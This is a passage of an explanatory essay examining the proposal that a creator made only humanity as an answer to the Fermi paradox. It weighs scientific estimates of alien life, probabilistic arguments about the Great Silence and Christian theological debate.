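# The proposal that we see no aliens because a creator made only humanity

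## What the proposal says, and what Webb's catalogue contains

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the many chances for intelligent life to arise beyond Earth and the lack of any sign of it. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked at lunch with Los Alamos colleagues in 1950 where everybody was, meaning extraterrestrials. Fermi never published on the question, but later writers developed it into an argument, notably Michael Hart, who concluded in 1975 that ours is the first civilization in the Galaxy. One religious answer, the uniqueness proposal, is that we see no one else because a creator chose to make only humanity.

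The paradox rests on the number of places where life might begin and the time it has had to spread. The Milky Way holds perhaps 200 to 400 billion stars, many of them older than the Sun, and the universe is 13.8 billion years old. In *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens ... WHERE IS EVERYBODY?*, the physicist Stephen Webb (2015) compresses the history of the universe into one year. On that scale, our species has existed for less than an hour. The earliest civilizations could have appeared in early summer, and one that spread from star to star might need only a few hours to settle the Galaxy.

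Yet astronomers have no confirmed signal, visitor or artefact from another civilization. The term "Great Silence" refers to this observation rather than to the puzzle it creates. The silence does not prove that extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI), meaning embodied intelligent beings native to other worlds, is absent. Robert Freitas illustrated this in 1984 with lemmings, which breed so fast that simple arithmetic suggests they should cover the Earth. Most people have never seen one, yet lemmings exist. Small probes among the asteroids would also escape our notice. An answer to the paradox may therefore explain either why other civilizations have gone undetected or why there are none.

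### Three claims

The uniqueness proposal is an answer of the latter sort, and it joins three claims:

- There is a creator of the universe.
- The creator intended humanity to be the only embodied intelligent species.
- That intention explains why we see no ETI.

The word "embodied" excludes angels and other spirits, since many people who believe in a creator also believe in them. The proposal is also compatible with microbes, forests or animals on other planets.

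A person can accept some of these claims without the rest. Many people who believe in a creator think it likely, or at least possible, that God made other intelligent species. Someone could also accept that God intended only humanity and still doubt that this explains the silence. If civilizations could never detect one another across interstellar distances, we would find no sign of others even if there were a thousand. The explanation also requires that the creator's intention be fulfilled. A God who wanted only one intelligent species but let chemistry and evolution run freely on billions of planets might end up with several.

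The claims leave open whether the creator made human beings directly or chose laws and starting conditions that would lead to intelligence exactly once. They also don't imply that the universe exists for our sake. A creator might have made the galaxies for other reasons and still put intelligent creatures on only one planet.

*Does the Bible Say We're Alone in the Universe?*, from the Christian organisation Reasons to Believe, states the claim about intention directly. It describes an argument, based on the sparing use of miracles in the gospels, that God needs technologically capable physical beings with spirit natures "on only one planet in the universe" to achieve the divine purpose.

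### Three titles in Webb's book

Webb's book is the best-known catalogue of answers to the Fermi paradox. The second edition discusses 75 of them. In ten, aliens are or were here; in 40, they exist but have escaped our notice; and in 24, they do not exist. The 75th is Webb's own view. The uniqueness proposal has no entry, although three of the titles could lead a reader to expect one.

The title that sounds closest to the proposal is "God Exists" (Solution 10), but Webb puts it among the solutions in which aliens are or were here. The entry begins with the suggestion that very advanced aliens would seem like gods to us, though Webb thinks we would know enough to regard them as master engineers. He then considers the idea that, since God is everywhere, a search for extraterrestrial intelligence would succeed if it found God. In both cases the divine being is what we are searching for, whereas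 in the uniqueness proposal God is the reason there are no aliens to find. Webb says he is "hopelessly unqualified" to argue about any of this and turns to physics.

The constants of nature, such as the strengths of the forces, seem to lie within the narrow range that permits life. If the strong nuclear force were four times weaker, for instance, there would be no stable nuclei and so no stars. The physicist Lee Smolin estimated the chance that a random set of constants would permit life as one in 10²²⁹, and looked for an explanation in something like natural selection. In his proposal, every black hole produces a new expanding universe whose constants differ slightly from its parent's. Universes that make many black holes would have many offspring, so after enough generations almost every universe would be good at making them. The most efficient natural way to make black holes is through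 the collapse of stars, so almost every universe would have stars. Stars bring heavy elements, chemistry and long stretches of time, which allow life to arise as a side effect.

In this picture, our own universe may have as many as 10¹⁸ offspring. Smolin's idea predicts that a change to any of the constants would leave a universe with fewer black holes. The prediction holds in the few cases that physicists have been able to calculate. But nobody has evidence that a black hole creates a universe, and Webb readily calls the idea speculation.

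Edward Harrison extended Smolin's proposal in 1995. He thought the link between black holes and life was too weak and proposed that intelligence might strengthen it. If Smolin is right, a civilization that wanted more intelligent life would have a reason to make black holes on purpose. Our descendants might do so, and an earlier civilization, in a universe with constants much like ours, might have made our universe. Smithsonian Magazine's account of Harrison describes a method for making a universe, from the physicists Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven, that starts with a black hole formed from about ten kilograms of matter.

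Webb remarks that such a civilization would "in a sense" be God, but Harrison's makers live under laws of physics and came from somewhere themselves, so they are not the creator the uniqueness proposal needs. They also make universes so that there will be more intelligent life, which gives no reason to expect only one inhabited planet. Webb is unsure that the idea could ever resolve the paradox to everyone's satisfaction. It would help if the makers could send a message into the universe they had made. If we found one, we would know that we have company in the multiverse, even if nobody else lives in this universe.

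The first edition, *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens ... WHERE IS EVERYBODY?* (2002), is the same on this point. "God Exists" is number 8 of its fifty solutions, in a chapter with the plainer title "They Are Here", and Smolin's universes already take up several pages.

"The Universe is Here for Us", Solution 51, is in the chapter where the proposal would belong, on answers that deny the existence of aliens. It presents the physicist Brandon Carter's argument from a series of improbable evolutionary steps, which, despite the title, does not appeal to purpose. Intelligent observers can only find themselves where every step happened, so their existence is no sign that the steps have happened anywhere else. Webb regrets Carter's label "anthropic" because it suggests that humanity is somehow necessary, and he adds that the same reasoning would apply to peacock feathers if we thought they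 were the most important thing an organism could have.

Solution 51 does mention religion, in a digression about the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler held that in a collapsing universe, a far-future intelligence could perform infinitely many computations and so resurrect everyone who ever lived as a simulation. His idea required the universe to collapse, but cosmologists later found that its expansion is speeding up. In any case, the idea concerns the end of the universe and has no bearing on who lives in it now.

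The closest entry is Solution 74, "Gaia, God or Goldilocks?" It takes its three names from the geophysicist David Waltham, who asked in his book *Lucky Planet* why Earth has had a fairly steady climate for some four billion years. When life began, the Sun gave off only about 70 percent of the heat it does today. Earth's oceans stayed liquid because the atmosphere held more greenhouse gas, which it lost at about the right pace as the Sun brightened. "Gaia" is the hypothesis that life itself regulates the planet through feedback. "Goldilocks" is the explanation that the warming and cooling trends canceled here by luck, unlike on most similar planets. "God" is the explanation that a benevolent deity tuned the conditions so that life, and humans in particular, could flourish.

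Webb gives the God option three sentences, the last of which is "Nothing else to say." Most of the remaining discussion is about how to distinguish Gaia from Goldilocks, with the Moon as the test case. Waltham's computer models suggest that if the Moon's radius had been ten kilometres larger and the young Earth's day ten minutes longer, Earth's axis would be starting to wobble chaotically about now.

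Even if Webb had developed this option fully, it would not amount to the uniqueness proposal. It explains why Earth is fit for life but leaves open what the deity did elsewhere. A God able to keep one planet's climate stable could do the same for a billion, so explaining an empty sky requires the further claim, which Webb never makes, that God did not want to.

### Dvorsky's list

George Dvorsky's short io9 piece *The 7 Least Plausible Solutions To The Fermi Paradox*, now on the website Gizmodo, does include the proposal. It is number 4, "God Created the Universe Just For Us", and Dvorsky's summary, that God deliberately created human beings to be alone, covers all three claims. Dvorsky traces the idea to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas and gives the American broadcaster Pat Robertson as a modern example. Robertson wanted NASA to stop exploring a cosmos of "nothing but gaseous balls and barren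 rocks" and called the Earth the place where God "has got an experiment".

Dvorsky considers the argument untestable and contrary to common sense, partly because the universe is so large. He accepts that we may well be alone but thinks there are better explanations than God. The list is some evidence that the proposal is in circulation, though nobody named in it defends the proposal as a solution to Fermi's puzzle; Robertson was criticising the space programme. The title also conflates two ideas, that God made only us and that God made everything else for us, and the universe's size is mainly an objection to the second.

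### Other answers that involve God

The proposal is easy to confuse with a suggestion by C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer and literary scholar. In the essay "Religion and Rocketry", reprinted in *The World's Last Night* (1960), Lewis wonders whether the vast distances between worlds might be "God's quarantine precautions", protecting other inhabited worlds from human sin. He expects that people who met a weaker species would enslave or exploit it, as they have often done to one another, and is thankful that travel to other worlds is still far off. A quarantine would be pointless without other beings to protect, so his suggestion allows for the aliens that the uniqueness proposal rules out.

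Lewis did not claim that other rational species exist, and a few sentences later he warns that there is not "a shred of empirical evidence" for them. He was writing about a possible meeting between humans and other species, not trying to answer Fermi. Quarantine is an incomplete answer because distance hinders travellers much more than radio signals, and because Dvorsky and others calculate that self-copying probes could spread through the Galaxy in as little as ten million years. It would account for the silence only if the other species also stayed at home and kept quiet.

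*God as the Answer to Fermi's Paradox*, a Latter-day Saint essay by R. W. Richey in the magazine *Sunstone*, argues in the opposite direction from the uniqueness proposal its title seems to promise. Richey reasons from the age of the universe that, even on a cautious guess, the oldest civilization would be a billion years ahead of ours. If it might have noticed us at any moment in that time, the chance that it first does so in the next hundred years is one in ten million, so either it already knows about us or it never will. Beings so old would have powers that looked godlike. They would have no use for our technology, and if they had wanted our resources or our extinction, they could have had either long ago. Richey thinks the remaining possibility is that they might want to help us, above all by improving our morals before we destroy ourselves. They would do this by communicating, which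 is safer and takes fewer resources than a visit.

To Richey this sounds like the Christian God, and especially like the God of the Latter-day Saints. Richey answers the question "Where is everybody?" by saying that they have been here throughout recorded history, that "We call them 'God'", and that we talk to them through prayer. On this view God is the missing extraterrestrial, which resolves the paradox. Richey therefore denies that there is any silence to explain, whereas the uniqueness proposal accepts the silence and gives a reason for it.

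The argument is weakest where it moves from what such beings might want to what people experience in prayer. Richey admits that two people can pray about the same thing and get different answers, and replies that a very patient helper might have reasons to be selective. That may be so, but a helper who answers almost at random is hard to tell from no helper. The essay also doesn't explain why we see no evidence of other civilizations in the Galaxy. Even if one became godlike and chose to work through prayer, others should have left probes or signals that anyone could find.

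### Natural rarity

Natural rarity, the nearest rival to the uniqueness proposal, doesn't involve God. On this view, intelligent life arises by natural causes, but so rarely that we are alone or nearly so. Carter's improbable steps and Waltham's lucky climate are both examples, and so is the answer Webb reaches at the end of the book, after criticizing 74 others. His conclusion is the same as in 2002, but he reaches it by a new route.

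A believer can also hold this view. God might have made a universe in which intelligence is extremely rare without intending exactly one case of it, and would then have been content with three or none in our part of the sky. Under the uniqueness proposal, there is only one because the creator wanted one. Under either view, a radio search is likely to find nothing.

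## Whether the silence is evidence for such a creator

Some Christian writers treat the Great Silence as evidence that a creator exists. Marvin Olasky does so in *The sounds of silence suggest that creation, not evolution, is true*, a column for the Christian magazine WORLD. He is answering the newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had written that the silence "makes no sense" in a galaxy with so many planets, and had suggested that advanced civilizations probably destroy themselves. Olasky argues that the silence makes no sense "if we believe in evolution", but may indicate that God exists and created life "here and nowhere else". He grants that God could have made life elsewhere, and calls the silence only "one more indication" in favour of creation.

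Reformed Perspective's *Why haven't we heard from ET?* makes a similar case. It argues that if life can arise on its own, evolution "would seem to demand" life on other worlds, but if life comes only by miracle, its rarity is easy to understand. The article adds that scientists with the best equipment have never made a living cell. That is weak evidence about what can happen in nature, where life had whole oceans and hundreds of millions of years in which to start. And if life is that hard to start, its rarity could explain the silence without a creator.

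The astronomer Hugh Ross makes the boldest claim, in an article on the Bible and extraterrestrials from Reasons to Believe, the organisation he founded. He says non-theists "have only one option". In his view, they must believe that nothing in nature prevents another Earth from forming, life from starting or something like humans from evolving, and so must expect a universe full of intelligent life.

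Eric Metaxas's widely shared Wall Street Journal article *Science Increasingly Makes the Case for God* (2014) also begins with the silence. In 1966 the astronomer Carl Sagan said that a planet needed the right kind of star and the right distance from it to support life. By Metaxas's count, about 10²⁴ of the universe's 10²⁷ planets should have qualified. As scientists discovered more requirements, the number of suitable planets fell to a few thousand, then to zero, and "kept going", until the odds were against life even on Earth. Metaxas puts the current list at more than 200 parameters, all of which a planet must meet perfectly. Since we exist despite these odds, he concludes that an intelligence probably arranged the conditions.

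Nobody can use both Ross's and Metaxas's arguments at full strength, because they depend on opposite premises. For Ross, life should be common if there is no God, which makes the silence surprising. For Metaxas, life should be nearly impossible if there is no God, so an atheist should expect the silence and be surprised that we exist.

### The dispute over Metaxas's odds

The physicist Lawrence Krauss (2014) answered Metaxas in a letter that the Wall Street Journal did not print. He wrote that we know many factors that mattered for life on Earth, but not what other combinations might allow life elsewhere. He added that if he listed everything in his life that led him to write the letter, the odds would look too small for anyone else ever to write one. Krauss also thought the odds of life had, if anything, risen, because astronomers had found more planets than they expected and biologists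 had found organisms in more extreme environments.

Krauss made the case again in a New Yorker article, which the biologist Jerry Coyne quotes at length in *Lawrence Krauss rebuts "Science increasingly makes the case for God"* (2015), a post on his website, Why Evolution Is True. Krauss argues that life adapted to the universe, so marvelling at how well the universe suits life is like calling it a miracle that everyone's legs are exactly long enough to reach the ground. Coyne himself objects that Metaxas uses God to fill a gap in present knowledge, and that science has filled many such gaps before.

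Even Metaxas's one detailed example of a planetary requirement is doubtful. He writes that without Jupiter to draw asteroids away, a thousand times as many would hit Earth. A reader's comment under Coyne's post cites simulations by the astronomers Horner and Jones in which Jupiter made asteroids and short-period comets hit Earth more often.

Reasons to Believe's *Does Science Make the Case for God, or Not?* defends Metaxas's conclusion with an analogy from poker. Every particular five-card hand is improbable, with odds of about one in 2.6 million, but a royal flush in spades is remarkable because it beats almost every other hand and there is only one way to get it, whereas 1,098,240 hands contain a single pair. Krauss's reply works only if human life is like an ordinary hand, with other routes to something similar, and so far nobody has shown that such routes exist.

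That is a fair answer to the point about the letter. But card players rank the hands before the deal, and the dispute here is about whether anyone had picked out human life beforehand. And no one has shown that there are no other routes to intelligence.

Reasons to Believe also concedes Krauss's point that arguing for God from unsolved mysteries is intellectually lazy. Metaxas had written that stars could not form if the ratio between two of the forces were off by one part in 10¹⁷, and Reasons to Believe corrects that tolerance to a fraction of a percent. In the second part of its reply, it concludes that the evidence supports belief in God but doesn't compel it.

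Other Christians disagreed about whether Metaxas should have made the argument. In Reasonable Faith's *God Explodes the Wall Street Journal*, the philosopher William Lane Craig welcomes it as a concise argument for a cosmic designer. The philosopher Francis Beckwith, quoted in the Catholic magazine *America*, objects that God "is not a scientific hypothesis" and that belief in God should not depend on the latest research.

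### What a non-theist should expect

Ross confuses what is possible with what is likely. Nothing prevents a well-shuffled pack of cards from coming out in perfect order, but nobody expects it to. A non-theist can instead accept that intelligent life is naturally rare, and the best-known argument for this is Carter's.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains that Carter began in 1983 with the coincidence that we appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's main lifetime of about ten billion years. Nuclear physics sets the Sun's lifetime and biology sets the pace of evolution, so Carter saw no reason for the two timescales to be so close.

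Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than a star ages, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, the coincidence remains unexplained. He preferred the third possibility, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than any star lasts. In that case, most planets never produce it. The few that do will tend to produce it late, because more time gives more chances, and any observers must be on one of those few.

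Carter attributed the slowness to a small number of "hard steps", each unlikely to happen within the star's lifetime. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he contrasts this view with a more optimistic one in which intelligent life appears wherever it can. Both views are naturalistic, so non-theists have at least two options.

Webb shows how small the numbers can get. Suppose intelligence requires k hard steps, each of which typically takes d years, and that there are p suitable planets, each habitable for t years. The expected number of intelligent species is then

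p × [t / (k × d)]ᵏ

Webb generously assumes that every star has a suitable planet, so p is 10²², and that each planet stays habitable for ten billion years. He sets d at 10¹² years, a hundred times the age of the universe. With twelve steps, the expected number of other species is 10⁻¹⁵, or one chance in a million billion that even one exists.

This result depends heavily on there being twelve hard steps. Carter first proposed one or two, and Andrew Watson later proposed four. With four steps and Webb's other figures unchanged, the formula gives about 400 billion species. The timing of our arrival doesn't favour twelve either. By Webb's formula for the typical time of emergence, twelve steps would put us 94 percent of the way through the habitable period, and four would put us 84 percent of the way through. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, we arrived at about 83 percent.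 We could still be alone with four steps, but each would have to take hundreds of times longer than Webb assumes.

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They list five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, as we would expect from Carter's model. But an event that seems unique need not have been improbable. Other lineages, for instance, might have made the same advance and then died out. Humans may have come late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become fit for them. If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligence may be more common than Carter thought, though they don't claim to have refuted him.

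### How likely an empty galaxy is

Nobody knows which of these pictures is correct, and *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this ignorance removes most of the puzzle. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life. The paper criticizes the usual practice of entering a single best guess for each factor, as if it were certain.

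Suppose, as a toy example, that the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. We should then expect 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of there being none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we instead draw each factor at random from its whole range, 21.45 percent of galaxies simulated this way are empty, because several factors are sometimes low together and the product is then far below one in a billion.

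Sandberg and colleagues then used ranges meant to reflect actual scientific knowledge. The mean number of civilizations in the Galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone at 52 percent for the Galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe. Taking the silence into account raised these figures to between 53 and 99.6 percent for the Galaxy and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe. The highest figures come from treating the absence of interstellar settlement as evidence. Failed radio searches of nearby stars change the result by only a few percentage points.

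Sandberg and colleagues' results depend heavily on how they treat the origin of life, whose rate they let vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, trace most of the very low results to this choice. When Sandberg and colleagues instead recombined estimates that other researchers had published, the chance that we are alone fell to 30 percent for the Galaxy and 10 percent for the observable universe. Even these lower figures are much too high to support Ross's claim that a non-theist must expect aliens to exist.

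Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reach a similar view with a different argument. They borrow an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone tests whether an unknown chemical dissolves in many beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, since dissolving in about half would require a delicate balance of conditions. If the same is true of life on Earth-like planets, then without further information a nearly empty universe is as likely as a crowded one.

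Some believers have welcomed these estimates. The Federalist's *Study: Humans Are Almost Surely The Only Sentient Life In The Universe* connects the work of Sandberg and colleagues with the verse in Genesis that gives humanity rule over the earth. The headline overstates their result, which allows at least a 15 percent chance that we are not alone in the observable universe. Their calculation also weakens the silence as evidence for God, because it shows that a galaxy could easily lack other civilizations even if there were no God.

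### An illustration with numbers

The argument from silence compares two probabilities: the chance of silence if there is a creator and the chance of silence if there isn't. Three quantities determine them:

- g is the chance that a creator, if there is one, makes only us.
- n is the chance that we are alone if there is no creator.
- q is the chance of silence if others exist.

If we are alone, silence is certain. If aliens exist, silence has probability q, assumed for simplicity to be the same with or without a creator. Let g be the probability that we are alone if there is a creator, and n the probability that we are alone if there isn't. The total probability of silence is then g + (1 − g)q, or q + g(1 − q), with a creator, and q + n(1 − q) without one.

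The values in this table are purely illustrative.

| Case | q | g | n | Silence with a creator | Silence without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| g and n swapped | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Company certain without a creator | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Company impossible without a creator | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Others hard to detect | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

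Silence favours a creator only if g is greater than n. In the starting example, someone who gave a creator a 50 percent chance would raise that to 62.5 percent on learning of the silence. If g and n were swapped, they would lower it to 37.5 percent.

Ross's claim amounts to setting n at zero, which makes the silence three times as likely with a creator as without one. Metaxas's odds imply that n is close to one, which makes the silence evidence against a creator. A creator who left intelligence to chance would produce a single intelligent species about as often as nature does, so g would differ from n only if the creator preferred one species or many. Which preference is more likely is a theological question.

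The strength of the evidence also depends on q. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled the chance that a signal would have reached us during the roughly 65 years in which we could have received one. Even with many habitable planets, the median chance was below 0.42 across a wide range of assumptions, and below 0.06 if life elsewhere typically takes as long as it did on Earth. These figures don't give q directly, because they include cases where nobody else exists, but they suggest that q could be well above 0.2. The model leaves out probes and settlers, whose absence would be stronger evidence. If q is high, the silence provides almost no evidence either way, as the last row of the table shows.

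The silence is no reason to prefer either the uniqueness proposal or the strict form of natural rarity, in which we are the only ones. Both predict silence with certainty, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same whatever numbers we start with. In the starting example, with even odds on a creator, the uniqueness proposal rises from 25 percent to 52, and being alone without a creator rises from 10 percent to 21. The ratio is five to two before and after.

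### Whether our own existence changes the result

The illustration takes our existence for granted. Kipping and Lewis defend that approach, calling our existence a "completely useless datum" about how common life is, since we could not have observed anything else. Daniel Whitmire disagrees, arguing that we should ask how likely life on Earth was before it began. Ten heads in a row is evidence that a coin has two heads, even though the tosses have already happened, and we judge that evidence by asking how likely the result was before the tosses.

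Baak and Snoek apply this reasoning to the Drake equation. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe were below 0.051, the chance of getting at least one would be under 5 percent, so they reject such low values. Webb's 10⁻¹⁵ would be far below the limit. In their version of the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues, the chance that we are alone falls from 26 to 2.4 percent for the observable universe, but only from 48 to 32 percent for the Galaxy. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that philosophers and statisticians dispute the premise.

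If Whitmire is right, n is lower and the silence is somewhat better evidence for a creator who wanted only us. The gain is small, however, because n drops most for the observable universe as a whole, where silence is the weakest evidence. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that the radiation we typically emit would be detectable from only about 18 parsecs (59 light-years) away.

Our existence might also support Metaxas more directly. If natural causes gave intelligence only one chance in a million billion of arising anywhere, a creator who wanted us would explain our existence much better than nature would. Our existence would then favor the uniqueness proposal over extreme natural rarity, which the silence can't do. A universe far larger than the part we can see would weaken this point, since very rare events could still happen somewhere in it.

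Milder forms of natural rarity would remain possible explanations in any case. If the expected number of civilizations is one, the chance of at least one is 63 percent, and Baak and Snoek calculate that a civilization that does arise has a 58 percent chance of being alone. Our existence also does not favour a creator of one species over a creator of thousands, because both would have made us.

### Testing the proposal

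One confirmed signal or artefact from an extraterrestrial intelligence would refute the proposal, so Dvorsky was only half right to call it untestable. However, no amount of silence would confirm it over rival explanations.

In *The Rest is Silence*, an essay on the website Centauri Dreams, Nielsen (2025) considers a universe that is sterile except for Earth and one that is full of life we haven't yet found. He calls these "empirically equivalent" at present, because no observation we can now make would tell them apart. Exploring the solar system could help us decide between them. If we found life that had begun independently of life on Earth, we would have reason to think that life starts easily. If we found none anywhere, the sterile universe would become more credible.

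Unexpectedly, a lifeless solar system would make the silence weaker evidence for a creator, because it would suggest that life rarely starts by itself and so raise n. Independent life on Mars or on a moon of Saturn would lower n and make continued silence more surprising to a non-theist. Nielsen imagines an extreme case in which our solar system is full of life and everything beyond it is sterile. That would need some explanation, though not necessarily a divine one.

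The proposal must explain something as well as be consistent with what we see. Sandberg and colleagues complain that people entertain many answers to Fermi's question, such as the idea that all other civilizations hide, only because they would account for the silence, not because they are independently plausible. Reformed Perspective likewise dismisses scientists' theories about the missing aliens as "just-so stories" whose only evidence is that nobody has contacted us. The same objection applies to its own suggestion that God made life only here, if the silence is the only reason to believe it.

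"God chose it" would fit any result. If we had found ten civilizations, we could say that God chose ten. Webb, who had "nothing else to say" about a deity who tuned Earth's climate, could have written the same here. A choice explains an outcome when we have a reason to expect that choice beforehand. If we already know that a friend hates crowds, that explains why she comes to dinner alone. To explain the silence this way, a believer needs a reason other than the silence itself to think that God would want only one intelligent species.

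## Why a creator might make only humanity, and why many believers doubt it

Most of the reasons for expecting only one intelligent species come from Christians, whose faith ties the world's salvation to one man who lived on one planet, and most of the replies come from other Christians.

### The Bible's silence

Kids Answers' *Aliens and the Bible* (2009), a children's article from the creationist organisation Answers in Genesis, gives the simplest argument. In Isaiah 45:18, God forms the Earth to be inhabited. Genesis 1 describes God creating plants, animals and people on Earth, but doesn't mention life among the lights in the sky, which are there to divide day from night, mark the seasons and shine on the Earth. The article infers that God designed the other planets for purposes other than life.

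This argument rules out all life beyond Earth, not just intelligent life, so a native microbe on Mars would refute it without refuting the uniqueness proposal. It also reads a lot into Isaiah. God could have formed the Earth to be inhabited without intending every other world to be empty.

Hugh Ross, in the Reasons to Believe article on the Bible and extraterrestrials, reports a subtler version based on angels, which appear in 38 of the Bible's 66 books. If God had also made embodied intelligent species on many planets, it seems odd that the Bible mentions angels so often and those species never. The usual reply is that the Bible leaves out a great deal that has no bearing on how humans can be saved. Angels have a place in the biblical stories because they bring messages to people, while a civilization that never had any contact with us would have no part in them.

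The Bible doesn't mention the Americas either, and anyone who had inferred from this that they were uninhabited would have been wrong. After Columbus, Christian theologians had to ask whether the people living there were descended from Adam and needed salvation, as the astrophysicist Howard Smith recounts in *Alone in the Universe* (2016). The French writer Isaac La Peyrère decided that they were not Adam's descendants and that the Bible was not the history of all humanity. Few Christians today would accept that conclusion.

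### One sacrifice for sins

The argument from Christ's death is stronger because it offers a reason God might choose not to make other species. If they sinned, it seems nobody could save them. Kids Answers holds that Christ died for the descendants of Adam, so his death can't atone for the sins of aliens, who are not his blood relatives. It adds that he could not have died again on their planet as one of them, because he died "once for all" (1 Peter 3:18) and remains human forever. Ross cites a similar passage, Hebrews 10:12–14, which says Christ offered a single sacrifice for all time, and calls it the one possible biblical constraint on extraterrestrial intelligence.

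To conclude that the universe is otherwise empty, the argument also needs the premise that God would never make a species that could fall and not be rescued. Traditional teaching about angels casts doubt on this premise. Parkyn (2019) explains in *The Divine Pedagogy*, a doctoral thesis in Catholic theology, that the angels faced a test of their own and that their decision was final. According to this teaching, God has already made creatures who could fall and not be rescued.

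Critics of Christianity have used the same argument in reverse. The revolutionary writer Thomas Paine, in *The Age of Reason* (1794), thought that Christian belief required a single inhabited world and that astronomy had made this unbelievable. The alternative, Paine wrote, was a Son of God who travelled from world to world "in an endless succession of death". Paine agreed with Kids Answers that Christianity is incompatible with aliens, but he rejected Christianity rather than aliens. Ted Peters, in *Astrobiology and Astrochristology* (2016), finds Paine's argument curious because Paine admitted that the single inhabited world was not a direct article of Christian faith.

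One way for believers to accept both is to suppose that aliens never sinned. Ellen White, a founder of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, taught in the 1800s that many worlds are inhabited but only ours fell. The scholar Paul Gutjahr, interviewed in KALW's *Religious leaders have been talking about aliens for much longer* (2026), explains that in White's theology these beings watch the Earth and learn about God's mercy from what happens here. This removes the difficulty, but only if every other species has avoided sin. The theologian Robert Russell predicts instead that aliens would show the same mixture of good and bad behaviour as humans.

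Another answer is that Christ's death on Earth was enough for everyone. The Scottish preacher Thomas Chalmers defended this in sermons that began in 1815, while calling the Earth a "paltry and insignificant portion" of the universe. The German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg drew on the Christian doctrine that the Logos, or Word, through whom God made everything, became human in Jesus. He thought that what the Logos did in one place could therefore matter to the whole of creation. Peters also favours a single incarnation. Aliens might never hear of it, but Christians already face the same problem with people who lived before Jesus or far from any church.

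The physicist and priest John Polkinghorne preferred the idea of many incarnations, and suggested that if "little green men" needed redemption, the Word would take "little green flesh". The theologian Paul Tillich also left room for this, holding that the incarnation was unique for humanity but that other worlds might have their own. Consolmagno, a Jesuit astronomer at the Vatican Observatory, answers Paine's mockery in his booklet *Intelligent Life in the Universe?* (2005) by pointing to the Mass, in which Catholics believe that Christ is present in a million places every day. But Catholic teaching treats each Mass as making the one sacrifice present again, so the comparison better supports Chalmers's view that one death reaches many worlds.

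Peters traces the disagreement to two views of what the incarnation was for. If it mainly revealed God's love, God might well repeat it wherever someone could understand it, but if it repaired a broken creation, once could be enough. The theologian David Wilkinson worries that many incarnations would separate the eternal Christ from the man Jesus, who might then seem only a good man whom God used. Parkyn argues for leaving the method open, since God is free to choose how to save each species.

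Even if all these answers failed, the argument would limit only the number of fallen species that God saves. Unfallen aliens could still fill the Galaxy, and we would need another explanation for their silence.

### Economy and plenitude

Ross reports an argument from the "economy of miracles", the sparing use of miracles in the gospels. Crowds and King Herod demand miracles from Jesus, who refuses every time, and some Christians infer that God performs only the miracles that a purpose requires. They take that purpose to be a new creation full of free beings who love God and one another forever. On their view, one intelligent species can supply those beings, so God has no need to make another, even an unfallen one.

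The gospels only weakly support this principle. Jesus's refusal to perform miracles on demand doesn't show that he never does more than necessary, and some of his miracles are lavish. He feeds five thousand people, and twelve baskets of food are left over. At the wedding in Cana, he turns six large stone jars of water into wine.

The argument also assumes that each intelligent species requires a miracle. If intelligence can evolve under laws that God made, further species would need nothing extra. Even if one species is enough, God wouldn't necessarily stop there, because someone who wants a world full of love might reasonably want more creatures capable of it.

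Plenitude is the idea that a good and powerful creator would make many kinds of beings, perhaps on many worlds. In Psalm 104, God fills the land and sea with creatures, and Reasons to Believe reports that many Christian scholars have taken this abundance as strong evidence for physical beings like us elsewhere. The Puritan minister Cotton Mather reasoned in the early 1700s that God was so great that life must exist on other worlds. The German theologian Joseph Pohle argued that God's glory demanded a universe full of intelligent beings. Consolmagno has only a "hunch" that God's creativity "couldn't possibly just stop with us", and says it could well be wrong.

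Life on Earth supports plenitude less than it seems to. The planet has millions of species, but only one builds radio telescopes. A creator who prefers this pattern might fill a billion planets with life and still make only one species able to search for others. The strong form of plenitude also makes the Great Silence harder to explain, because it predicts that intelligent life is common.

Both arguments depend on the assumption that we can work out what God would do from what God is like. Many theologians have resisted this. In traditional Christian teaching, God did not have to create anything, and so was free to make a second intelligent species or not. This freedom counts against both the claim that God must have made others and the claim that God would not have.

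### Aquinas and the condemnation of 1277

Dvorsky, like others, traces the uniqueness proposal to Thomas Aquinas. The usual source is an article in the *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 47, article 3), which the Christian Classics Ethereal Library (CCEL) has online as *Whether there is only one world?* Aquinas rejects the view that there are many worlds, but he first presents two arguments for it. The first is that God's power is infinite and could have made many worlds. The second is that many worlds would be better than one, because many good things are better than a few.

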